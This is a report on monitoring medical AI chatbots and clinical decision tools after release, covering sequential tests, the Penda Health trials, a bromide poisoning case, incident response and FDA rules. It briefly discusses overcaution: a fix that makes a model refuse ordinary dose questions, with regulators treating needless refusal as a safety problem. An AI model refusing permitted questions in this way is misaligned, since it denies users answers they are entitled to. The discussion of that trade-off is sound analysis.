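A team that runs a separate test at the 5% significance level every week has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changes. Li simulated the common practice of retesting the most recent results whenever a new one arrives, and found that it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

Control charts and sequential tests are designed for repeated looks. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running score. To detect a doubling from 1 to 2 per 1,000, it works like this:

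1. Start at zero.
2. Add 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, for each severe error.
3. Subtract 0.001 for each sound answer.
4. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Investigate when the score reaches a chosen threshold, such as 3.

Every 1,000 answers subtract 1 from the score. At the old rate they also add 0.69 on average, so the score keeps returning to zero, but at the doubled rate they add 1.39, so it climbs. With a threshold of 3, the chart raises a false alarm about once in 69,000 answers and takes an average of about 5,900 answers to detect a doubling. A team that reviews 1,000 answers a week would notice a doubling after about six weeks and investigate a false alarm roughly every 16 months. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms but slower detection.

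The sequential probability ratio test uses the same score without the reset. It stops with an alarm if the score reaches an upper limit and with an all-clear if it reaches a lower one. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest using both methods to track how often clinicians disagree with a judge model, but they have not yet tried this.

### The record in vaccine and drug safety

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network that links vaccination records with later diagnoses, has used these tests the longest. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes how the network began testing new vaccines weekly. The original test required investigators to choose in advance what size of increase to look for. For one vaccine, they looked for both a 20% increase and a doubling, and got opposite answers. If the true increase is 20%, the data fit "no increase" better than "doubled", so a test for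 a doubling can wrongly rule out an increase.

The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. At each look, the test finds the size of increase that best fits the data and measures how much better it fits than no increase. Before they start, investigators calculate an alarm threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm over the whole planned period at, say, 5%.

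The network found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox carried about twice the risk of seizures as giving the chickenpox vaccine separately, so US authorities changed their advice. The network also provided early reassurance about a meningitis vaccine after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder.

However, nine of the ten signals that the network's monitoring produced over three years were false alarms. The causes included imprecise background rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, and chance. In early trials of the system, better data collection at the health plans made a newer whooping cough vaccine appear to cause more seizures than the old one, when it actually caused fewer. A chatbot team could make the same mistake if it improved its hallucination detector in the same month it updated its model.

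There is less experience with drugs than with vaccines. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a retrospective test of MaxSPRT on records from about eight million insured people. The test detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two control drugs. But Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, searched for studies published from 2018 to mid-2024 and found no rapid monitoring of this kind for medicines other than vaccines. One reason they give is that vaccine reactions tend to appear within a short, well-defined period, whereas a drug's harms can take months or years. Rapid monitoring suits errors in a chatbot's answers because a reviewer can find them immediately, but it may not suit the harm those errors cause.

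### Drugs, conditions and languages that stand out

Disproportionality analysis looks for a drug, condition or language that appears among errors more often than expected from its share of use. Suppose clinicians have confirmed 400 severe errors, 12 of which concern methotrexate. If methotrexate appears in 0.5% of all answers, we would expect it to account for only two of those errors.

| | Severe errors | Other answers |
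|---|---|---|
| Mentions methotrexate | 12 | 4,988 |
| Does not | 388 | 994,612 |

The usual measure is an odds ratio, which here is (12 × 994,612) ÷ (388 × 4,988), or about 6.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 11. Under a common drug safety rule, used in *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, a result is a signal if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three cases.

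Drug regulators have weaker data. They receive voluntary reports of suspected side effects and often don't know how many people took the drug, so they compare reports about that drug with reports about others. Publicity can prompt a surge in reports about one product. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) warns that misread results have caused unjustified alarm and obscured true signals with noise.

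A chatbot company can count every answer that mentions methotrexate, which removes the main weakness. But the comparison is fair only if reviewers were equally likely to catch an error whichever drug it concerned. If the detector tends to flag unfamiliar drug names, answers about those drugs will seem to contain more errors than they do.

### One false dose, given to everyone who asks

Suppose a service gives a million answers a month, of which 1,000 contain severe errors and 100 state a child's dose of one rare drug. After an update, the model gives ten times the right dose in all 100. The same update happens to fix 100 unrelated severe errors, so the overall rate stays at 1 per 1,000 and the CUSUM chart shows nothing unusual.

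A random sample of 4,000 answers has about a 67% chance of including none of the 100 wrong ones. Asking the model the same question repeatedly would produce the same mistake each time, and a judge model might share it.

Grouping identical claims can reveal errors that become more common after a model update. Software extracts each dose from the answers, along with the drug and type of patient, and converts the dose to standard units. It then counts how many answers make each claim before and after the update.

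| Dose stated for the rare drug | Answers before the update | Answers after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mg per kg | 100 | 0 |
| 1 mg per kg | 0 | 100 |

When 100 answers repeat the same false dose, a pharmacist can find all 100 errors by checking one new claim. If 50,000 answers with doses contained only 3,000 distinct claims, 200 of them new, checking the new ones at two minutes each would take less than seven hours. The version log shows when the false dose first appeared.

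The team should also compare every distinct dose with a drug reference at least once, because a false dose that the model has given since its first release would not appear as new. Claims without numbers, such as "safe in pregnancy", are harder to group because their wording varies. Grouping conversations by topic is too coarse to separate a right dose from a wrong one. For example, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's software sorted each country's conversations into 36 to 53 topics, which was useful only for learning what people asked about.

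### Many comparisons and small groups

A team that looks for unusual error rates in many groups will find some by chance. OpenAI's physicians cover 1,274 pairings of language and specialty, and testing each one monthly at the 5% significance level would produce about 64 false alarms each time. Dividing the 5% threshold by 1,274 would keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but the tests would then miss many real problems.

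The Benjamini-Hochberg method is a compromise that limits the expected share of false alarms among the signals. It ranks the results from smallest to largest p-value, the chance of a result at least that extreme if nothing were wrong. Each p-value is compared with a limit that rises down the list, here from about 0.00004 for the first result to 0.0004 for the tenth. The team finds the last result on the list that meets its limit and investigates it along with everything ranked above it. *Reported adverse events following monovalent varicella vaccination in children aged 1–12 years* used this method to reduce false signals in US vaccine reports. A single confirmed tenfold overdose is enough reason to investigate without such a test.

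Results for small groups are especially noisy. In the Bern pilot that Noori and colleagues describe, a CUSUM chart briefly crossed its warning limit because the intensive care model seemed to be performing much worse for one sex. The gap then shrank, and the researchers think it probably reflected small numbers of patients. But ignoring small groups is also risky. In their New York pilot, a model predicted that about 32% of patients would miss evening appointments, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so the error barely affected the average. A team can still monitor small groups by pooling several months of data or combining similar groups before testing them.

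### Pooling data across hospitals

If one hospital reviews 400 answers a month, it needs 20 months to reach the 8,000 required to detect a doubling in errors from 1 to 2 per 1,000 answers. Twenty such hospitals could pool their reviews and reach that number in a month. Pooling is even more useful for finding clusters. If two doctors a month ask about the rare drug at each of 50 hospitals, two matching answers at one hospital would attract little attention, but 100 across all of them would stand out.

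The hospitals would need to use the same case definition, record which model and prompt produced each answer, and have reviewers who are about equally strict. They should also keep separate rates for each site, because a bad prompt at one hospital might barely raise the pooled average.

Hospitals would not have to share patients' records. In the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a coordinating center sends the same program to every health plan. Each plan runs it behind its own firewall and returns only a few counts, such as how many people were vaccinated that week and how many had a seizure. Davis warns against asking for more, because extra questions raise the cost and slow the weekly reports. Even these counts can require full-time programmers to clean the data. Hospitals also send late corrections, and *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (2026) notes that most sequential tests assume that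 data already used will not change.

Kellogg and colleagues propose a similar "monitoring commons", in which hospitals log their use of language models in a standard form. Hospitals that use the same model would benefit most, since they could all receive the same false dose. Pooling data across developers could reveal errors that different models share, perhaps because they learned from the same outdated source. Competing companies would then have to disclose their errors to one another or to a body they all trust. A company could begin by sharing confirmed false claims, without sharing any conversations, so that the others could test their own models for them.

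## Reports of harm and links to patient outcomes

Logs record a model's answers but rarely what happened to the people who read them. Reports from patients and staff begin with an injury or a near miss, and someone then has to determine whether the model's answer contributed to it.

### What voluntary reports catch and miss

A reviewer reading a log sees only the text. A report can add that a parent gave a child the suggested dose, that the child was already taking another medicine, or that a pharmacist noticed the mistake and refused to dispense the drug. It can also reveal that an answer that looks sound is dangerous given what the user planned to do. Roustan and Bastardot (2025), in *The Clinicians’ Guide to Large Language Models*, want hospitals to collect reports of errors and near misses from staff so that staff can learn which subjects a model handles badly.

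Most harms probably go unreported, because someone has to suspect the answer first and a convincing fabrication raises no suspicion. If a model invents a reassuring normal range for a blood test and the patient puts off seeing a doctor, everyone may blame the disease. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, point out that people without clinical training often cannot check what a chatbot tells them, which they consider especially hazardous for the roughly 80 million Americans with limited health literacy.

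A patient who suspects the answer may have deleted the conversation or may remember only the gist. A nurse can use the hospital's reporting system, but someone who asked a chatbot at home may not know whether to tell the developer, a doctor or a regulator. Liu and Liu want developers to offer complaint channels and adverse-event reporting.

### Why a count of reports gives no rate

Suppose a chatbot company receives 20 reports of injury in a month. If users report one injury in ten, there were about 200 injuries, but if they report one in 1,000, there were about 20,000. To estimate the total, the company needs to know what share of injuries users report, which it can't work out from the number of answers the chatbot gave.

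That share also varies between products and over time. A hospital tool may have 40 reports and a public chatbot two because hospital staff have a form to fill in, so the hospital tool may still be safer. When the VA adds its planned AI category to its reporting system, reports that mention AI will probably rise even if errors do not.

A single report of a wrong dose is still useful, because the company can search its logs for the same dose and count how often it appears in a known number of outputs.

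The Food and Drug Administration's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE), the main US collection of device reports, has the same limits. It combines mandatory reports, such as those from manufacturers, with voluntary ones from patients and clinicians. According to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, some of MAUDE's descriptions are incomplete or wrong, and nobody can use it to determine how common an event is because events may be underreported.

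The FDA had authorized 950 devices using AI or machine learning by August 2024, but *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* says it is unclear how well MAUDE captures their kinds of fault. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted MAUDE reports into 27 broad categories of device problem. One category covers all software, including AI systems, so reports of a fabricated finding and of a frozen screen could both fall into it. Many public chatbots may not appear in MAUDE because it covers medical devices and, as Liu and Liu note, developers may avoid review before release by marketing a product as nonclinical.

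The AI Incident Database, a public website, accepts reports about any kind of AI. Its entry on one poisoning case contains several reports about the same man, so a count of reports would overstate the number of people harmed.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the medical account of that poisoning. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. He said at first that he took no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and his doctors put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

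A blood test seemed to show that the man had far too much chloride. The hospital's chloride test gives falsely high readings when the blood contains a lot of bromide, a related chemical that was once common in over-the-counter sedatives. After consulting poison control specialists, the doctors decided bromide poisoning was the most likely explanation. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per liter, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

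As the patient improved, he explained that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay and was still well two weeks later.

The man's doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. They infer from the dates that he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but they do not know how he phrased his question, whether he said he would eat the substitute, or whether the answer included a warning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The test shows that the model could produce such an answer, but not that it gave one to this patient. Live Science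 asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, and a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which users should not rely on its output as their only source of truth.

Bromide almost certainly made the man ill. His bromide level was extreme, his symptoms fit, and they faded after he stopped taking it, though an antipsychotic drug may have helped. It is much harder to establish that ChatGPT caused him to take bromide. Investigators of drug reactions can check whether symptoms stop when the patient stops the drug, but they can't do the same with a chatbot's answer, because the person has already read it. He had also already decided to give up chloride, and he might have found bromide on a website instead.

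The case report suggests that the swap he read about was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. If so, the statement was true, and the error was a missing warning rather than a hallucination. A reviewer who saw the answer in a log might well have passed it. The doctors learned of the answer only because the patient recovered enough to tell them, and they advise colleagues to consider AI when asking patients where they get health information. Asking early matters because the patient may still have the conversation.

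### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Defenders of medical AI often argue that fabrications are harmless when a clinician checks the output, as Ontario's procurement minister did. Biro and colleagues tested this claim in a 2025 simulation with 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors.

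On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, or about 53 of 80 chances to correct one. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the problem, and only one doctor fixed all four drafts. Epocrates reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Of the doctors, 90% considered the drafts trustworthy.

The study was small and involved no real patients. Doctors might take more care when patients could be harmed. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the study were faulty, and doctors who see one dangerous draft in 1,000 could easily become less watchful.

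Live use looks somewhat safer, mainly because clinicians ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York City, who used 19.4% of the drafts. If they used faulty drafts as often as sound ones and missed two-thirds of the errors, about 13% of faulty drafts would reach patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it. This is only weak evidence that they catch false statements, because drafts also tend to be too long and some edits may only shorten them. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a newer Dartmouth study of 146,000 real messages, which found that drafts often relied on irrelevant or inaccurate medical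 details. The study compared drafts with what doctors would write, so it does not show how often doctors would have caught the mistakes.

Penda Health, a clinic network in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to warn clinicians about possible mistakes. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records of real consultations there from July to September 2024. The physicians found hallucinations in 50 records (3.4%), mostly wrongly expanded acronyms or drug names, and actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Of those 115 recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the clinician's final notes.

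At least 65 of the 115 harmful recommendations came in visits without any hallucination, so a monitor that looked only for hallucinations would have missed most of them. Checking the tool's advice against local guidelines would not have helped much either, because the reviewers judged it consistent with them in 99% of visits. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), which summarizes the review, adds that unsuitable medicines made up 46.2% of the harmful recommendations. Follow-up found no resulting injuries.

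Penda's own earlier audit had found no unsafe advice in 99 cases. If 7.8% of outputs had been harmful then, the chance of finding none would have been about 3 in 10,000. The two teams must have applied different standards, or the tool or its cases must have changed. A hospital that uses its own staff for an audit should have outsiders check some of the same cases.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly whether people can filter a model's advice. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and then revised the plan. A physician later examined and treated the same patient, so the workers' plans could not hurt anyone. The researchers had trained the workers to treat the feedback as potentially flawed and adopt only what they agreed with.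 The workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

These workers had less training than doctors, and disagreeing with a physician is not always an error. The physicians in NOHARM also failed to use much of the good advice they received. Clinician review stops some errors, but a hospital has to measure how many before relying on it as a safeguard.

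### From a wrong answer to an injury

The evidence for each step from a wrong answer to an injury usually sits in a different place.

| Step | Evidence in a clinic | Evidence for a public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a wrong answer | Log and expert review | Log and expert review |
| The reader believes it | Edits to a draft or plan | A follow-up question, if the user replies |
| The reader acts on it | Prescriptions and test orders | Usually nothing, unless the user returns |
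| The patient suffers harm | Later visits, test results and follow-up calls | Medical records, if the user agrees to share them |

Multiplying the rates at each step gives only a rough estimate of injuries. Suppose a million answers contain 1,000 severe errors, readers believe half of them and act on half of those, and one action in ten causes an injury. The total would be 25 injuries, but if each of the three rates could be half or twice as high, it could range from about 3 to 200. Measuring outcomes directly is therefore better where possible.

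Patient outcomes are weak evidence of a model's effect without a comparison group. Doctors tend to seek help with their hardest cases, so patients whose doctors consulted a model may do worse even if its advice was excellent. Random assignment removes this bias. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes trials that randomize clinicians or whole institutions.

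A staged rollout can provide the same comparison without denying anyone the tool for long. If 20 clinics adopt it in random order, five a month, the team can compare clinics that have it with those still waiting. Because the comparison is made within the same month, an outbreak of malaria, for example, would affect both groups. Randomizing individual clinicians within a clinic makes the groups more alike, but clinicians who use the tool may influence colleagues who don't. One Penda clinician reported a "ripple effect on non users of AI".

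The team also has to choose what to measure. According to the primer, deaths matter most but have many causes besides the model, while a wrong prescription is easier to trace to the model's advice. Researchers often compromise by having physicians check patients' charts for errors.

The Nigerian study shows a weakness in this method. Academic physicians who read the notes rated the AI-assisted plans more highly, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests for malaria, anemia and urinary infection did not show more appropriate treatment either, although the health workers had changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The model had only the health worker's notes to work from, so it could make a note more complete and consistent without correcting what the worker had failed to notice. Chart reviewers also rely on the written record,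 so they can miss the same things.

### The Penda Health study

The largest comparison of this kind took place at 15 Penda clinics between January 30 and April 18, 2025. Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians at each clinic to use AI Consult. After some clinicians left, 57 with the tool handled 20,589 visits and 49 without it handled 18,990. These add up to 39,579 visits, but Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849.

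AI Consult runs in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one means there is a comment the clinician can read. A red alert interrupts the visit, and the clinician has to acknowledge it but can still ignore the advice. For clinicians without the tool, Penda ran the software in "shadow mode", which recorded the alerts they would have received without showing them.

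The physicians who rated a sample of visits found fewer errors among clinicians who had the tool. The error rates in this table are approximations calculated from the published reductions for the main period, which began on March 1.

| Type of error | Visits affected without AI Consult | Visits affected with it | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
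| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Korom and colleagues estimate that using the tool in all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 of them and treatment errors in about 29,000.

Some of the improvement may be due to how Penda introduced the tool. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then made the tool faster and began coaching the clinicians who had it, recognizing good users and showing each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group. The study therefore tested the tool and the coaching together.

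Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better to raters who saw only the record. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Any improvement in care came with longer visits, with a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit from the AI. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients can also be poor judges of their treatment. Those who received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only suitable ones (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

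Any Penda employee can file a patient safety report. Staff filed 12 during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the group without the tool. In six of the 12 cases, the tool's warnings might have prevented or reduced the harm if a clinician had seen and followed them. Two of these patients died. One, a young adult with chest pain, was in the group without the tool. The software had recorded several red alerts for this patient, but no clinician saw them. The other, an infant, was in the AI group. The tool had recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not appear reliably in those early weeks. Anyone who runs a tool in shadow mode should decide beforehand whether someone will look at the most serious alerts.

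In three other cases, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. In one, a woman in early pregnancy received a medicine that is unsafe at that stage. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice created a new danger.

This is only partly reassuring. Even if staff had reported every harm, finding no harmful cases in 20,589 visits would, by the rule of three, be consistent with a rate of up to about 1.5 per 10,000, or 58 a year across Penda's clinics. Staff almost certainly did not report every harm. The physicians' ratings imply treatment errors in roughly 20,000 of the study's visits, while there were only 12 safety reports. Most of those errors probably did no lasting damage, but more than 12 likely led to harm or a near miss.

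### The randomized trial that followed

A trial at Penda's 16 clinics then tested whether fewer documented errors meant healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

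Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. Kawangware, for instance, contributed 329 to the AI group and 24 to the control group. The trial rules out a large effect in either direction but not a modest benefit.

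Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records again preferred those from the AI group, which had 1.7 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan. The AI group had better records but no clear improvement in patients' health. This fits the Nigerian results, but there are other possible explanations. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, 14 days is a short time, and Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool during the trial.

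An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that accompanied red alerts. It rated 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe. Clinicians ignored the advice in 23.2% of cases and followed only part of it in another 57.3%. The panel considered their response justified in 28.4% of cases. Since most of the advice was sound, clinicians probably erred more often by disregarding good advice than by following bad advice.

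Reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths) to the tool, but the numbers were too small to establish safety. The confidence interval for death or hospital admission ranges from 70% lower odds with the tool to 94% higher odds. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting a modest difference in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

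### Counting prevented errors as well as new ones

Harm reports leave out benefits, because nobody files one when a tool prevents an injury. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a Penda clinician named Njeri who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Her account has the same weakness as the bromide case, since nobody can know what she would have done without the tool. But a monitoring system that records cases like the bromide poisoning and omits cases like the infant's will make AI look worse than it is.

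Clinicians make many mistakes without AI, so a tool that sometimes invents facts can still reduce the total. This is the best argument against judging a medical model by its fabrications alone. In the review of 1,469 Penda records, 67 harmful recommendations reached the final notes, but the tool also led clinicians to remove all the risk from 118 unsafe plans. A hospital that switched the tool off because of the harmful recommendations would also have lost these corrections.

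Those two numbers can't simply be subtracted, because one fatal dose could do more harm than dozens of unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions. The people harmed, such as newborns given wrong doses, may also be different from the people helped.

Penda's results are also weak evidence about public chatbots, because AI Consult comments on a plan that a trained clinician has already made, whereas a person at home may have nothing to compare the answer with. Studies of public chatbots should compare them with what users would otherwise have done, such as searching the web, waiting or seeing a doctor. In the Oxford trial, people who used a chatbot were no better at choosing a course of action than those who used their normal sources.

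A hospital can keep a comparison going after the first rollout by giving each major update to a random half of its clinicians for a few weeks. It can then compare all errors in care, whatever their source, between the two halves. It still needs logs and harm reports to detect dangers too rare to show up in that comparison. The hospital should also keep a separate count of the errors the tool introduces, even when the overall result is favorable, because the developer may be able to correct an error such as a false dose without losing any of the benefit.

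## Acting on a confirmed problem, and the law on monitoring

When reviewers confirm a dangerous error, the company has to stop the model from repeating it, find the people who read it, and check that the fix works. In the earlier example, 100 answers after an update gave a child's dose of a rare drug as 1 mg per kg, ten times the right amount.

### From confirmation to closure

A pharmacist checks the claim against the drug's official label and confirms that it is wrong. An overdose this large could kill a child, so the team blocks dose answers for the drug within hours, before anyone knows what caused the error. Users who ask are referred to a pharmacist. The block affects only the three or four people a day who ask about the dose.

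The team then reproduces the error. The update changed both the model and the prompt, and the service also looks up a drug reference before it answers, so the team replays the logged questions, changing one component at a time.

| Model | Prompt | Reference page | Wrong doses in 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | Original | 50 |
| New | Old | Original | 50 |
| Old | New | Original | 0 |
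| New | New | Reworded | 0 |

The page lists the dose beside the strength of the liquid medicine, 1 mg per mL, and the new model confuses the two.

To find out how many people were shown the false dose, the team needs to check more than the 100 matches, because some answers may give only a total, such as 12 mg for a child who weighs 12 kg. The pharmacist therefore reads all 400 answers that mention the drug, which takes about 13 hours, and finds 12 more with the false dose. The 112 answers went to 95 users. The number of children at risk could be higher or lower than 95, because some users are doctors with several patients and others never gave the drug.

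The team now has four ways to deal with the error.

| Action | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the topic blocked | Nobody receives the false dose | Nobody receives the right dose either, and some people will ask another chatbot |
| Correct the source | Removes the cause of this error | Other pages with the same layout may still mislead the model |
| Change the prompt | Could prevent similar misreadings | May alter answers to every other question |
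| Return to the old version | Removes every error that the update introduced | Brings back the errors that the update fixed |

In the example, the update also fixed 100 unrelated severe errors, so returning to the old version would remove the new errors but bring those 100 back. The team would do better to keep the block, reword this page and others with the same layout, and lift the block after testing. If the update had fixed nothing, the old version would be safer, provided the company could still get it. If a hospital rents its model, the developer may have withdrawn the old version.

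The company should write to all 95 users. The message has to state the wrong dose, the right dose and what to do if a child has already taken the drug. A notice that "an answer has been updated" would not prompt a parent to call a poison center. Where a user is a hospital doctor, the company should also tell the hospital's pharmacy, which can look for prescriptions at the wrong dose. The company will need a public notice to reach people who used the service without an account. Replies may reveal injuries that were not recorded in the logs.

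Fifty correct answers are too few for a final test because, by the rule of three, the model could still be wrong up to 6% of the time. With 300 correct answers, across several wordings and languages, the bound falls to 1%. After lifting the block, the pharmacist reads every live answer about the drug for a month. The team can then close the case but should keep the questions in its permanent test set, because a later update could bring the error back.

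### When a fix causes new errors

A change to the prompt affects every answer, so it can do more damage than the error it was meant to fix. For example, adding a fact-extraction step in Asgari and colleagues' note-writing experiments greatly increased hallucinations.

A fix can also make the model refuse questions it used to answer correctly. Suppose the team tells the model to give a dose only when it is certain, and refusals rise from 1% to 3% of the 50,000 dose questions users ask each month. The model would refuse 1,000 more questions a month to prevent 112 wrong answers. That could be worthwhile if all 112 were potentially fatal, but rewording the page would prevent them without the extra refusals.

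Regulators are beginning to treat needless refusal as a safety problem. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which suggests testing whether a device stays within its intended scope. A device that refused too much would also fail that test, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers.

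A retest should include the questions that went wrong, similar ones about other drugs, and ordinary questions that the model ought to answer. About 800 ordinary dose questions would usually be enough to detect a rise in refusals from 1% to 2%. Software can count most refusals, so this part of the test is inexpensive.

### Setting thresholds before release

A team that waits for an emergency to decide what counts as unacceptable will be deciding under pressure to keep the product running. Staff may also disagree about who has the authority to block a topic outside working hours.

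A simple rule weighs the harm of wrong answers against the value of right ones. Let p be the share of answers on a topic that are wrong, H the harm from a wrong answer and B the benefit of a right one. Blocking the topic does more good than harm when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, or:

p > B ÷ (B + H)

If a wrong dose does 999 times as much harm as a right dose does good, the team should block the topic once more than one answer in 1,000 is wrong. If a wrong answer about mild hay fever does only four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 20%. People will argue about these weights, which is a good reason to choose them before anyone knows which product they will affect.

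The thresholds for one service might look like this.

| Finding | Action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeatedly gives an answer that could kill | Block the topic | 4 hours |
| The severe error rate is clearly above the agreed maximum | Return to the old version, if it was safer | 1 day |
| The control chart reaches its alarm threshold | Pause updates and look for the cause | 1 week |
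| Refusals of ordinary questions double | Revise the latest fix | 1 week |

Liu and Liu also want differences between groups of users, such as a higher rate of unsafe advice in one language, to trigger an audit and then repairs.

### United States

Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on January 29, lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

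1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software.

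Whether the FDA oversees software as a device can depend on how urgent the medical situation is. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a doctor can be exempt from enforcement, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot, because the FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the basis for a recommendation. Software that offers only one recommendation technically fails the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

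A tool that answers clinicians' questions with references could therefore be exempt from device law, including all of the law's monitoring duties. The exclusion depends heavily on the clinician's ability to check the answer. That is a weak safeguard if clinicians miss as many errors as the doctors did in the simulation by Biro and colleagues.

Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers has no such exclusion and meets the definition of a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026* (2026) describes separate guidance on general wellness products. Makers of these products must avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

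A device maker generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause one if it happened again. These duties begin when the maker learns of a problem, and they don't require it to review a random sample of outputs.

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the FDA to order a maker to collect and analyze data on a device after its release. This power covers only certain moderate- and high-risk devices, such as those whose failure would probably have serious health consequences. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, note that the FDA considers its authority limited and lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much. Section 522 is therefore better suited to investigating a particular concern than to routinely monitoring every medical chatbot.

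The FDA has not required routine monitoring. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in real use, what should trigger a closer evaluation and how people respond when performance declines. The request did not propose any rules, and comments closed on December 1, 2025.

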